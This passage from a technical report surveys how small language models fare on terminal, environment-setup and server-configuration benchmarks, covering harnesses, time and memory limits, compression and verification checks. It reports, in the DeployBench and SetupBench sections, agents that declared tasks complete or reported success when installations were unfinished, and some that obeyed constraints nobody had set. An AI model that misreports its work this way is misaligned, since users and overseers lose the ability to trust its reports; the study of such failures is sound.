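| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 61.4 | | 33.9 |
| Terminus 2 | 37.9 | 56.1 | 45.5 | 35.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | | 24.7 | 41.5 |
| Pi | | | 42.7 | |
| Codex CLI | | | 34.8 | 49.6 |

The scores in the Qwen3.6-27B column come from different testers, time limits and levels of compression, so only large differences between them are meaningful. OpenHands was the worst harness for both Qwen models but beat Terminus 2 and mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5. Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, was the best for GPT-5, but with Qwen it produced malformed commands and so many infrastructure errors that the tester had to retry tasks and combine the results by hand to get the 34.8% score. The harness at the top of the leaderboard may therefore work badly with a small model.

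Even one team's harness changes over time. *Tmax 9B*, the download page for the model that Ivison and colleagues trained, lists earlier results on a different container system. Qwen3.6-27B scored 40.5% on version 2.1 in the earlier round and 43.6% in the later one, a difference within the margin of error. But Qwen3.5-9B rose from 41.9% to 49.4% on the Lite set between rounds, without any further training.

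### Time limits and slow models

Terminal-Bench treats the time limit as part of the task. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the best score on the leaderboard, but it had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student extra time in an exam. The Terminal-Bench team took the score down. OpenBlock then reran its agent under the proper limits and regained first place. Alibaba's three-hour runs would break the same rule.

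The time an attempt takes is roughly

turns × (text to read ÷ reading speed + text to write ÷ writing speed + running time of the commands).

A model that takes 40 turns and writes 1,000 tokens in each needs nearly 15 minutes for the writing alone at 45 tokens per second. At 90 tokens per second it needs half as long, which leaves time to notice and fix a mistake. Small models tend to write quickly, but they lose much of this advantage if they reason at length or need more attempts to get a command right. Reducing the amount of reasoning may not help, since Qwen warns that this can cause more failures and retries and make the whole task take longer.

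Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time. Timeouts were the main cause of failure for the weakest agents, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B in Terminus 2. Both models ran on a commercial hosting service, so timeouts aren't confined to home hardware. The verifier still checks the container after a timeout, and 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed. In those cases the agent had finished the work but was still checking it or hadn't yet declared it complete.

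They then extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original. For GPT-5.4, Codex CLI had beaten Terminus 2 by about 20 points under the normal limits, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of Codex CLI's apparent advantage in ability was therefore due to speed. Speed probably also explains some of the harness differences for Qwen3.5-9B, because Ivison and colleagues kept the normal limits throughout.

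The small models also solved many more tasks with more time, but their scores levelled off below those of the larger models. Some Qwen3.5 attempts still ran out of time at the longest limit, so those models may be able to score slightly higher with even more time. Extra time doesn't help when the model ends the attempt itself, and zhiyuanhusf found that in most failed attempts the model had declared the task complete.

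The repairs in version 2.1 barely changed the Qwen scores, and the same experiment suggests that slow machines were not the main reason. When Buchanan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B far more time, the models still solved about as many tasks with the repairs as without them. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks even when nothing is wrong with them.

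Alibaba reports 51.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on version 2.0, but the model's entry on the public leaderboard is 24.6%, according to AI-Radar. The leaderboard's time rule probably explains part of this gap, but the gap is 27 points, nearly twice the drop that zhiyuanhusf saw for the 27-billion-parameter model. The entry also used a different harness, little-coder, and AI-Radar doesn't give the hardware or the level of compression, so the rest of the gap could have several causes. The 24.6% is best read as a score for that whole setup, and it is a poor guide to what the model could do in a better one.

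### Memory and processor limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and a number of processor cores for each task, but testers enforce these differently. Some systems kill a container as soon as it exceeds its memory allowance, while others allow a brief excess. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. The uncapped setting scored 6 points higher than the strict one.

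Raising resources to about three times the recommended amounts mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent must have been solving tasks it could not solve before.

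Memory limits can affect how AI models do on one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models first install several large Python data science libraries. Under a strict limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A strict limit therefore rewards using little memory, while a generous one rewards any approach that works. Both skills are useful, but a single score doesn't show which one the test measured.

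Anthropic saw the same pattern across its own models but didn't test others rigorously, and no one has run an equivalent experiment on a small model. The effect could be larger for a small model that tends to use memory-heavy libraries, or smaller for one that rarely gets far enough into a task to need the memory.

The kind of container also matters, particularly for operational work. Ivison and colleagues ran version 2.1 in a system that doesn't give the agent true administrator rights. They had to leave out a task about configuring a Git server because the remote-login program SSH didn't work properly there. They dropped four Lite tasks for similar reasons, including one on inherited file permissions. These exclusions hardly affect the overall score, but they remove the kind of task system administrators would care about.

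For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits. The team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that left the scores unchanged. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time under the resulting eight-hour limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens over its leaderboard run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Small models could also hit the limit. In zhiyuanhusf's run of Qwen3.6-27B with generous limits, several tasks took between 8 and 14 hours or got stuck.

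### Compression and the speed of a home graphics card

Most published scores for small models come from data-centre hardware. Ivison and colleagues, for example, used an H200, a graphics card with far more memory than any gaming card. A home user has to compress the model to fit it on a smaller card.

Compressing a model to 4 bits seems to have little effect on its score. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał found that a 17 GB 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B matched the full 55 GB model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The test has only 89 tasks, so it could easily have missed a loss of a few points, but not a large one. A 1-bit copy scored about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

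Transcript length may be the tighter constraint. Migdał estimates that the 4-bit copy leaves room for about 64,000 tokens of context on a 24 GB card, a quarter of what Alibaba allowed in its version 2.0 runs. Once the transcript outgrows that space, the harness has to shorten it, and the model may lose an error message it needs. Buchanan and colleagues had to make Terminus 2 summarise earlier for Gemma 4 31B, even with about four times that much room, because the harness had been leaving too little space for another turn. Users can also compress the working memory, as the tester did in the 42.7% run in Pi, but there was no uncompressed run to compare it with.

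The effect of speed is harder to assess because no published test seems to have changed only the speed of the graphics card and measured the effect on the score. The closest is Fizeau's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which reports results for an agent called fiz running Qwen3.6-27B through a cloud service, on a local Nvidia card and on an Apple computer. The Nvidia card, using a 4-bit copy of the model, generated text faster than the cloud service but took about twice as long per task, because it was slow to process the 50,000 to 150,000 tokens of context in each turn before it could begin its reply.

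At an illustrative reading speed of 3,000 tokens per second, a model takes 33 seconds to read 100,000 tokens. Reading that much on each of 40 turns takes 22 minutes, during which the model writes nothing. Nearly all of the transcript is the same as on the previous turn, so software can keep the earlier results and process only what is new. Fizeau estimates that this would cut the wait before each reply by a factor of 5 to 10. The Apple computer, running a less compressed 8-bit copy, was slow at both reading and writing.

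Halving a model's speed has the same effect as halving its time limit, apart from the time that commands take to run. Small models solved many more tasks when Buchanan and colleagues gave them more time, so a slow graphics card would probably lower their scores under the normal limits. It should matter much less under an eight-hour limit.

### Which limits remain outside a test

Someone who runs an agent at home can remove several of these limits. They can choose the harness that suits the model, and a single agent doesn't have to share the graphics card with 19 other attempts. They can also give the agent true administrator rights, though it could then do more damage.

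An agent can take eight hours to install software overnight without any harm, but when it has to restore a crashed web server, the server stays down while the agent rereads its transcript. Alibaba's three-hour scores may therefore be the better guide for routine maintenance, while the scores under the tasks' own limits are probably better for emergencies.

Memory limits still apply on a real machine, and they can be stricter than in the tests. Few home computers have the 32 processor cores and 48 GB of memory that Alibaba gave its containers, so a large installation may still run out of memory. The graphics card also limits how much of the transcript the model can use. When a test runs out of memory, that attempt ends and the next starts in a fresh container. On a real machine, the operating system may kill whichever program is using the most memory, which could be the one running the model.

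## Can a small model install a software project's dependencies and get it running?

Environment setup starts from a bare machine and a copy of a project's source code, called a repository, and ends when the software runs. Most of the work is installing dependencies, the other software the project relies on. A well-kept project may need a single command, while others take an experienced developer hours. Installation can fail in several ways, including by running out of memory.

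Small models can do some of this work, and training them for it helps a great deal. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to write installation scripts matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, although both succeeded on only about 6% of a deliberately difficult set of Python projects. On a different test, a 30-billion-parameter model that could read error messages and try again succeeded in about 40% of cases, about as often as the best large models in the comparison. There seem to be no published results for small models on the strictest tests, which require the software to do its actual job.

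### Why installations fail

Some packages need a system library that the project's own files don't mention. In an example from *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), cargo, Rust's build tool, stopped because the file `libgcc_s.so.1` was missing. Running `apk add libgcc` fixed it. But the error message gives only the file name, so the agent has to know which package contains the file, and package names differ between Linux distributions.

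An agent can also choose the wrong version of the programming language. Tablib, a Python library for handling tables, needs Python 3.9 or later. It has no installation instructions, but a configuration file lists this requirement. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) describes one agent that chose Python 3.8 and failed, and another that read the file and installed tablib in a few commands.

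Old code may depend on functions that no longer exist. SILT, a storage system from 2011, uses parts of a library called TBB that later versions dropped, so installation commands alone can't get it running. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave the task to several models. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line replacement for the missing part, edited eight other files and got SILT to work. GPT-5.4-Mini made the easy substitutions, couldn't do the rest, and reported that the job was incomplete.

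Version conflicts arise when two packages need different versions of a third. Suppose that a Python project asks for version 2.0 of numlib and version 2.1 of plotkit (both invented). The package manager pip refuses to install them:

```
ERROR: Cannot install numlib==2.0 and plotkit==2.1 because
these package versions have conflicting dependencies.
The conflict is caused by:
    The user requested numlib==2.0
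    plotkit 2.1 depends on numlib<2.0
```

A Python environment can hold only one version of a package, so the agent has to either downgrade numlib or upgrade plotkit. The message doesn't show which change the project needs. The agent searches the project's code for numlib and finds a call to a function that first appeared in version 2.0, which rules out downgrading. It then lists the available versions of plotkit and finds that 3.0 accepts numlib 2.0. The command `pip install numlib==2.0 plotkit==3.0` succeeds. The agent still has to run the project's tests, because plotkit 3.0 may have removed something the project uses.

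The agent might also take a shortcut and install the packages one at a time. If it installs plotkit 2.1 first, pip adds an older numlib along with it. If it then installs numlib 2.0, pip replaces the older copy, prints a warning about plotkit, and ends with exit code 0, which indicates success. Both packages are present, but the program may crash as soon as it uses plotkit.

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with fhempy, a home-automation project. The project uses Poetry, a package manager that records the exact version of every package in a lock file. When Poetry reported a conflict, an agent called Repo2Run repeated similar commands and then switched to pip. This bypassed the lock file, so other packages ended up at the wrong versions and more of them broke.

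Version conflicts may be less common than missing packages. *PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) examined scripts that GPT-4o had written to set up 40 difficult Python projects. Only two of the scripts worked. In ten projects, the code used packages that no configuration file listed. In nine, the script skipped an optional group of packages that developers need, such as testing tools. Syntax errors affected four projects, version conflicts three, and a missing system package only one. The last number is probably too low, because the paper's check detects a missing system library only if its absence stops the installation.

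### EnvBench

EnvBench, from JetBrains Research, tests setup on 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin, two languages that run on the Java Virtual Machine (JVM). To make the benchmark hard, Eliseeva and colleagues wrote simple scripts that install what a project's configuration file lists, then removed the 62 Python projects and 309 JVM projects that these scripts could set up.

The agent writes a shell script, which the benchmark runs in a fresh container. If the script finishes without error, the benchmark runs a second check. For Python projects, a program called Pyright reads the source code and lists any imports (requests to load a package) that it can't match to an installed package. A single missing import counts as failure. For JVM projects, the code has to compile.

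Eliseeva and colleagues compared three approaches. In the zero-shot approach, the model receives the project's documentation and configuration files and writes the whole script without running anything. Installamatic is an agent that first searches the repository for relevant documents and then writes the script. In its developers' study, it set up 21 of 40 Python projects, but those projects were more popular, and Eliseeva's team didn't let it retry after a failure. The Bash agent runs commands and reads their output for up to 30 rounds, and its final script consists of the commands that worked.

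| Approach | Model | Python | JVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | GPT-4o | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Zero-shot | GPT-4o mini | 4.6% | 11.1% |
| Installamatic | GPT-4o | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Installamatic | GPT-4o mini | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Bash agent | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Bash agent | GPT-4o mini | 5.5% | 26.8% |

Both models are hosted, and OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, so the table contains no small-model results. It does show that the approach can matter more than the model. Seeing command output roughly tripled GPT-4o's success on JVM projects, while replacing GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini lowered the Bash agent's success rate by less than 3 points. Seeing the output made little difference for Python (22 projects instead of 18). One likely reason is that a JVM project that won't compile produces an error the agent can see, whereas a missing Python import causes no error until that part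 of the code runs.

These rates understate how often the agents would succeed on ordinary projects. If the best agent had also set up every project that the simple scripts could handle, it would have succeeded on about 21% of Python projects and 52% of JVM projects.

The import check may also be impossible to pass for some of the Python projects. Two experienced developers wrote scripts for 30 of them, and all 30 ran without error, but only 20 passed the check. Some of the other ten projects relied on obsolete packages, and some chose their imports while running, which Pyright can't follow. The best automatic approaches passed three of the same 30, so they could still improve a lot.

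### Training an 8-billion-parameter model to write the script

PIPer is a version of Qwen3-8B that Kovrigin and colleagues trained for the zero-shot version of this task, with reasoning mode switched off. They trained it on 228 of the EnvBench Python projects and kept 96 for testing. Compressed to 4 bits, the model takes up about 4 GB and fits on most gaming graphics cards.

In the first of two training stages, supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B learned to imitate scripts written by the larger Qwen3-32B. The team randomly picked 2,500 scripts that had run without error. They didn't require the imports to resolve, and judging by Qwen3-32B's own results, most of these scripts probably left something uninstalled.

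The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes scripts and receives a reward for each one. Running every script in its own container would have been slow and expensive. Instead, GPT-4.1 read each script and predicted what would happen, including the exit code and the number of missing imports. The reward for a script was

- −1 if the model's answer contained no script;
- 0 if GPT-4.1 predicted that the script would end with an error;
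- max(1 − missing imports ÷ 100, 0) otherwise.

If GPT-4.1 predicts that a script will finish with 12 missing imports, the script gets a reward of 0.88, nearly as much as a perfect one, even though it would fail EnvBench. The reward depends much more on whether the script finishes than on whether it installs the last few packages.

The table gives the number of successes on three tests. The EnvBench column "per run" is the average over five runs.

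| Model | EnvBench, per run (of 329) | EnvBench, pass@5 | Repo2Run, pass@5 (of 420) | Terminal-Bench, pass@10 (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Small models* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| PIPer, first stage only | 13.0 | 25 | 98 | 2 |
| PIPer, second stage only | 11.8 | 19 | 77 | 9 |
| PIPer, both stages | 19 | 27 | 103 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.6 | 17 | 64 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
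| *Hosted models* | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.6 | 15 | 84 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 29 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 43 | 106 | 45 |

On EnvBench, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from fewer than 3 successes per run to 19, level with GPT-4o and slightly above a model four times its size. Memorising the training projects can't explain the gain, because the trained model, PIPer, also improved on the 96 projects kept for testing. It averaged 5.2 successes on them, compared with 0.2 for the original Qwen3-8B, 4.8 for GPT-4o and 7.4 for GPT-5.

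Most of the gain came from scripts that no longer crashed. Qwen3-8B's scripts finished without error for about 35 of the 329 projects, and PIPer's for about 146, as expected given the reward. Of PIPer's scripts that finished without error, about 13% resolved every import, almost the same share as for GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. GPT-5 did better overall because more of its scripts finished, about 198 per run.

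Retries helped GPT-5 more than PIPer. Over five attempts, GPT-5 set up 43 different projects and PIPer set up 27. But PIPer set up slightly more projects in five attempts than GPT-5 did in one, at less than a fourteenth of the price. Retries are practical for this task because anyone can run Pyright after each attempt and keep the script that passes.

Repo2Run is both an agent and a set of 420 Python repositories, none of which appear in EnvBench. It also uses a different check from EnvBench: the testing tool pytest must load all of a project's test files without an error. PIPer set up 103 of the projects, over three times as many as Qwen3-8B and almost as many as GPT-5. PIPer's training therefore carried over to new projects and to a check that its reward wasn't modeled on.

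PIPer's gains in environment setup didn't carry over to other terminal work. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, it solved 4 tasks in ten attempts, half as many as the model it started from. With the first training stage alone, it solved only 2. Kovrigin and colleagues suggest that imitating complete scripts made the model worse at working over many turns, where it has to react to output. They also conclude that the trained models genuinely improved at handling the terminal, but on Terminal-Bench only the version trained with reinforcement learning alone beat the original model, solving 9 tasks instead of 8. PIPer is better understood as a specialised tool for writing scripts that an agent could call on.

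### Small models that can try again

Unlike a typical terminal agent, PIPer can't react to errors. The best evidence on small models that can react to them comes from *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and from a model that another team later trained for the same kind of task.

Multi-Docker-Eval has 334 cases from 40 repositories in nine programming languages. In each case, the model receives a repository, a description of a problem and the correct fix. It must write a recipe for a container in which the software runs, and a test that fails on the original code and passes after the fix is applied. A model that installs everything correctly can still fail by writing a bad test, but installation was the bigger obstacle. Averaged over the models, the container failed to build in 36% of cases, and test scripts were missing or broken in 18%.

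In *DockSmith*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B by supervised fine-tuning on records of successful container builds, including the errors along the way and how they were fixed. The model's success rate doubled after this training.

| Model | Success on Multi-Docker-Eval |
|---|---|
| *Small models* | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 19.5% |
| DockSmith (the same model after training) | 39.7% |
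| *Larger open-weight models* | |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 23.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.7% |
| *Hosted models* | |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.5% |

DockSmith's lead over the large models is too small to rely on. Cases from the same repository share most of their dependencies, so the 334 cases are more like 40 independent trials. On that scale, the 4-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 equals fewer than two repositories. The 20-point gain over the untrained model equals about eight, which is much harder to explain by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also dates from May 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how DockSmith would perform against the frontier models of 2026.

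The harness may have helped DockSmith too. Fu and colleagues ran the models in SWE-Builder, which divides the work among four agents: one reads the repository, one writes the container recipe, one writes the test script and one analyses failures. Average success was 30.6% in SWE-Builder and 8.9% in RepoLaunch, where a single agent types commands. Zhang and colleagues generated DockSmith's training records with an extended version of the pipeline they used for the test, so DockSmith was trained on records from a nearly identical harness, and the other models presumably were not. Zhang and colleagues report no Multi-Docker-Eval score for DockSmith in a plainer harness.

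Success also depended heavily on the programming language. DockSmith succeeded in 63% of cases in Go and 51% in Python, but only 19% in Java and 16% in C++. Its success rate in C was 20%, the same as before training. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern, succeeding in 67% of cases in Go and 9% in Java. Go and Python have standard tools for fetching packages and running tests, while C and C++ projects often need particular compilers and system libraries.

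Notes from earlier installations might help a small model without retraining. Chen and colleagues collected 667 of them, each giving a problem, its cause and the command that fixed it, and had their agent look up the most relevant ones before starting. They tested it on 112 cases in nine languages, none from the projects that supplied the notes. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 24% to 46%, and that of the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 rose from 62.5% to 75%. Neither counts as a small model here, but the weaker one gained more, which is encouraging for people who run models at home.

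The notes also made some results worse. DeepSeek-V3's success rate in C and C++ fell from 68% to 60%, perhaps because a fix that works for one compiler can be wrong for another. In one Python project, a plain `pip install` would have worked, but the notes led the agent to make elaborate preparations, and it failed.

### What counts as a working installation

One of DeployBench's tasks is to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's main package, wrote a toy model to test it, and reported success once the toy model ran. The installation could have passed a weaker check, but the benchmark ran a short version of an experiment from the AdaLoRA paper, and the experiment crashed because another package, `huggingface_hub`, was missing.

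The weakest check is whether the script ended without error. With GPT-4o, 94% of the Bash agent's Python scripts on EnvBench passed, but only 6.7% also resolved every import. The 94% figure is high partly because the agent's final script left out any command that had failed.

Checking the imports with Pyright catches packages that the script didn't install. But Pyright only reads the code, so it can't detect when an installed package will crash because a system library is missing. Collecting the tests with pytest checks more, because pytest has to load each test file and the packages it imports, but it doesn't run the tests.

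Running the tests is an even stricter check. Chen and colleagues count an installation as successful if the tests finish, even if some fail, because a failed test may reflect a bug in the project. Multi-Docker-Eval requires a test result to change after the fix is applied, which is hard to achieve unless the relevant code runs.

A project's tests may still not cover what the user wanted the software for. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), the programs for training and using a research model must run without further installation once the data is in place. *EnvAgent* (2026) uses 2,108 weighted checks of structure, configuration and function across 54 repositories. SetupX covers a project's documented commands as well as its tests, and DeployBench runs an experiment from the paper that the software accompanies.

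| Check | Where | Best small model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script ends without error | EnvBench, Python, zero-shot | PIPer, 44% | GPT-5, 60% |
| Every import resolves | EnvBench, Python, zero-shot | PIPer, 6% | GPT-5, 8% |
| Tests can be collected | Repo2Run, five attempts | PIPer, 25% | GPT-5, 25% |
| Test fails before the fix and passes after | Multi-Docker-Eval | DockSmith, 40% | DeepSeek-V3.1, 38% |
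| Tests and documented commands work | SetupX | not tested | Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6, 92% |
| Experiment from the paper runs | DeployBench | not tested | GPT-5.3-Codex, 51% |

The projects, harnesses and dates differ from row to row, so the percentages don't fall steadily down the table. Only the first two rows apply different checks to the same scripts. None of these studies tested Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.8-27B, which score much higher than Qwen3-8B on Terminal-Bench, so the small-model column is probably out of date.

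### SetupX and the value of an independent check

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark from 100 of the EnvBench Python projects, 44 of low difficulty, 37 of medium and 19 of high. After an agent finishes an installation, a second agent, the "prosecutor", looks for problems by trying the imports, some of the documented commands and the tests. A third agent, the "judge", then checks each reported problem by running its own commands. The installation passes if the judge confirms none of them, and faults in the project's own code don't count against it.

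Three existing setup tools had success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher by their own checks than by the judge's verdict. The gap was widest for the EnvBench agent, where 90% of projects passed Pyright but only 38% passed the judge. That 90% is far above the two-thirds that human experts reached under EnvBench's rule of no missing imports, so Zhou and colleagues probably either applied a looser rule or selected easier projects.

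The paper's own agent, also called SetupX, succeeded on 92 projects, compared with 73 for Claude Code and 59 for ExecutionAgent, a specialised setup tool. All the agents used the same hosted model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, so the differences came from the harness. A failed installation can alter other packages in ways that are hard to undo, so SetupX takes a snapshot of the container before trying a risky fix and can return to any earlier snapshot. It also looks up notes on past fixes. Without these notes, it succeeded on 82 projects.

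The comparison somewhat favours SetupX, because its agent can call a checker while it works that looks for much the same faults as the final judge. In the high-difficulty group, SetupX passed 79% of projects and Claude Code passed 63%, a difference of only three projects.

Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Opus 4.6 left the score at 92% and raised the cost about tenfold. A good harness may matter more than using the strongest available model, at least once the model is fairly capable. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a small model, so it is unknown how far down in size this holds.

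They also assembled 22 scenarios in which several repositories must work together, such as a client and its server, or a plugin and the program that hosts it. Human reviewers graded the results. SetupX and Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line agent, each completed 17 scenarios fully or mostly, but SetupX completed six fully and Qwen Code only one. Qwen Code usually started the services but left something unfinished. In some cases pytest was missing, and in others it had collected the tests without running them.

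### DeployBench and stopping too early

DeployBench has 51 tasks, based on software that accompanied scientific papers from 2008 to 2025. For each task, the agent receives the paper, its code and a new virtual machine with almost nothing installed. It can't use ready-made containers. In 22 tasks, it must also set up a graphics card, including the drivers. Time limits range from 10 to 60 minutes. A hidden test then runs a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments.

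All five models that Wang and colleagues tested were either too large for a home graphics card or of undisclosed size. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the most tasks, 26 of 51, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 14 and Grok 4.20 with six. GPT-5.4-Mini, the cheap model in the group, solved only four, and none of the 25 in AI and machine learning. The harness, OpenHands, might also lower a small model's score, since Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B both got their lowest scores on Terminal-Bench tasks when using it.

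In 102 of the 181 failed attempts, the agent ended the work itself before reaching a time or step limit. In 60 of those, it reported success. GPT-5.4-Mini stopped early in 42 of its 47 failures, and its failed attempts lasted less than six minutes on average, so more time probably wouldn't have helped it much. Some agents had checked only whether a package imported or a help message appeared. More often, they had run a real check that was easier than the hidden test, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with AdaLoRA.

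After a command failed, agents read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time in successful attempts and 36% of the time in failed ones, where they more often waited or repeated themselves.

DeployBench hides its test to find out whether an agent can judge when the job is done. Someone installing software for their own use can tell the agent which command must work before it stops. That would probably have exposed the missing package in the AdaLoRA task, but it wouldn't have helped GPT-5.4-Mini with SILT, where the agent knew the installation was incomplete and couldn't write the code to finish it.

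## Can a small model configure servers, databases and background processes?

Installing software leaves files on disk that remain after the agent finishes. A web server or database also has to be running when someone connects, perhaps weeks later. It has to return correct results, read its own files without exposing other files, and start again after a reboot.

In the tests published so far, the best small models configured servers, databases and background processes successfully in about a third of attempts, and the weakest in less than a tenth. These models all date from 2025 or build on models from 2025. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B would probably do better, but there seem to be no scores for them on this kind of work.

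### Why a server can disappear when the agent finishes

A process is a running program. A service is a process that stays in the background and waits for requests, such as a web server, database or mail server. Other programs usually reach it through a port. Persistent configuration is stored in files that programs read each time they start. A setting typed into a shell lasts only until that shell closes.

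Suppose that an agent has to run an inventory application (an invented one) on port 5000. It types:

```
cd /srv/inventory
export DB_PASSWORD=winter
python3 app.py &
curl -s localhost:5000/items/1
```

The `&` puts the application in the background, and the last command returns the first item in the inventory. The agent marks the task complete, and the harness closes the terminal. Linux then sends a hangup signal to the shell. The shell passes the signal to its background processes, which exit by default. When the verifier connects a few seconds later, nothing is listening on port 5000.

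The agent tested its work too early. If it had started the application with `nohup`, which makes a program ignore the hangup signal, the application would have responded to the verifier. But it still wouldn't run after the machine restarted, because nothing would start it again. The database password would also be lost, since it existed only in the closed shell.

On most Linux servers, a program called systemd starts the services. The agent could describe the application to systemd in a file:

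```
[Service]
WorkingDirectory=/srv/inventory
EnvironmentFile=/etc/inventory.env
ExecStart=/usr/bin/python3 app.py
User=inventory
Restart=on-failure

[Install]
WantedBy=multi-user.target
```

The command `systemctl enable --now inventory` then starts the application and sets it to start at every boot. The password now comes from a file, and systemd restarts the application if it crashes.

The `User` line runs the application under its own account instead of the administrator's, which limits the damage if someone breaks in. But if the agent created the data files as administrator and left them unreadable to other accounts, the service will get a "permission denied" error even though the agent's own checks succeed.

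Most containers don't run systemd, so `systemctl` fails inside them. Instead, a command in the container's recipe usually starts the service. When Docker saves a copy of a container, it stores the files but not the running processes. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup agent that saves such a copy after each stage of an installation and can return to it when a later stage fails. If an early stage started a database, the database must be restarted after the agent returns to a saved copy.

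HerAgent also repeats the whole installation in a clean container before accepting it. This exposes anything that worked only because of the live session, such as the password in the example. An agent without such a harness could get some of the same benefit by testing in a new shell.

### How a verifier tests a running service

The installation tests in the previous section don't require a program to keep running. Eliseeva and colleagues check imports or compile the code, and Wang and colleagues run a short experiment. A test of a service has to connect to the port, send a real request and compare the reply with the correct one.

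For the inventory application, a weak verifier might only check that port 5000 is open, but any program can open a port. Requesting item 1 is a better test, although an agent could pass it by serving a fixed page that lists the item. A stricter verifier would add an item with a random name, read it back, restart the service and read it again. It could also try to connect with the wrong password and check that the connection is refused.

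Ivison and colleagues include checks of this kind in their training tasks. The verifier sends requests over one or more protocols, the agreed formats that programs use to communicate. These include HTTP, used for the web, and SMTP, used for mail. For example, a test could send a message to a mail server and then look for it in the recipient's mailbox. Some tasks require several services to work together. More protocols and conditions make a task harder, since a single wrong reply can fail the whole attempt.

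### SetupBench

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested agents on 93 tasks that each start from a bare Linux sandbox. Li and colleagues count 54 tasks that set up a repository. *Setup Bench*, the instructions for running the benchmark, lists 15 tasks that set up a database and 8 that set up background services. That leaves 16 that resolve dependency conflicts.

The database tasks cover MongoDB, MySQL, PostgreSQL, Redis and SQLite. For each database, one task runs a script that changes the machine before the agent starts, so the agent can't assume the machine is clean.

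Every task has a single success command, a line of shell code that the tester runs after the agent has finished. For a Redis task it might look like this (also an invented example):

`redis-cli ping | grep -q PONG && echo "Setup successful"`

If the database answers, the line prints the message and the agent passes. The agent fails, with no partial credit, if the database stopped when the agent's session ended. One line can chain several checks together, but the agent only has to satisfy the checks in that line. This one would pass a database that accepts connections from anyone on the internet.

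Arora and colleagues ran the tasks in the OpenHands harness and found low success rates across the categories. Depending on the model, the agent set up 21 to 31 of the 54 repositories (38.9% to 57.4%) and completed 3 to 8 of the 15 database tasks (20.0% to 53.3%). The rate for background services is imprecise because that category has only eight tasks, so each one changes the rate by 12.5 points.

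In some failures, the agent's changes to the environment didn't last beyond its own session, so someone who logged in afterwards would not have had a working setup. In others, the agent left out development tools or obeyed constraints that weren't in the task.

The agents took between about 1.6 and nine times as many steps as an efficient human would have, meaning that 38% to 89% of their actions were unnecessary. Extra steps take time, and on a real server they can also leave things behind, such as a second copy of a database that starts at boot and takes the port the original needs.

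None of the known SetupBench results come from a small model. Li and colleagues attribute the original repository scores to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both large hosted models from 2025. Bin and colleagues later ran all 93 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, which solved 55 of them (59.1%). They used mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness than OpenHands, and ran each task once.

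Bin and colleagues also searched each transcript for a final check, which they defined as any verification within the last five actions or the last fifth of the attempt, whichever was longer. They found one in only 36.6% of the SetupBench tasks, though their detection rules may have missed some. An early check is often enough when the result is a file on disk, but it is less reliable for a service, which can stop after the check.

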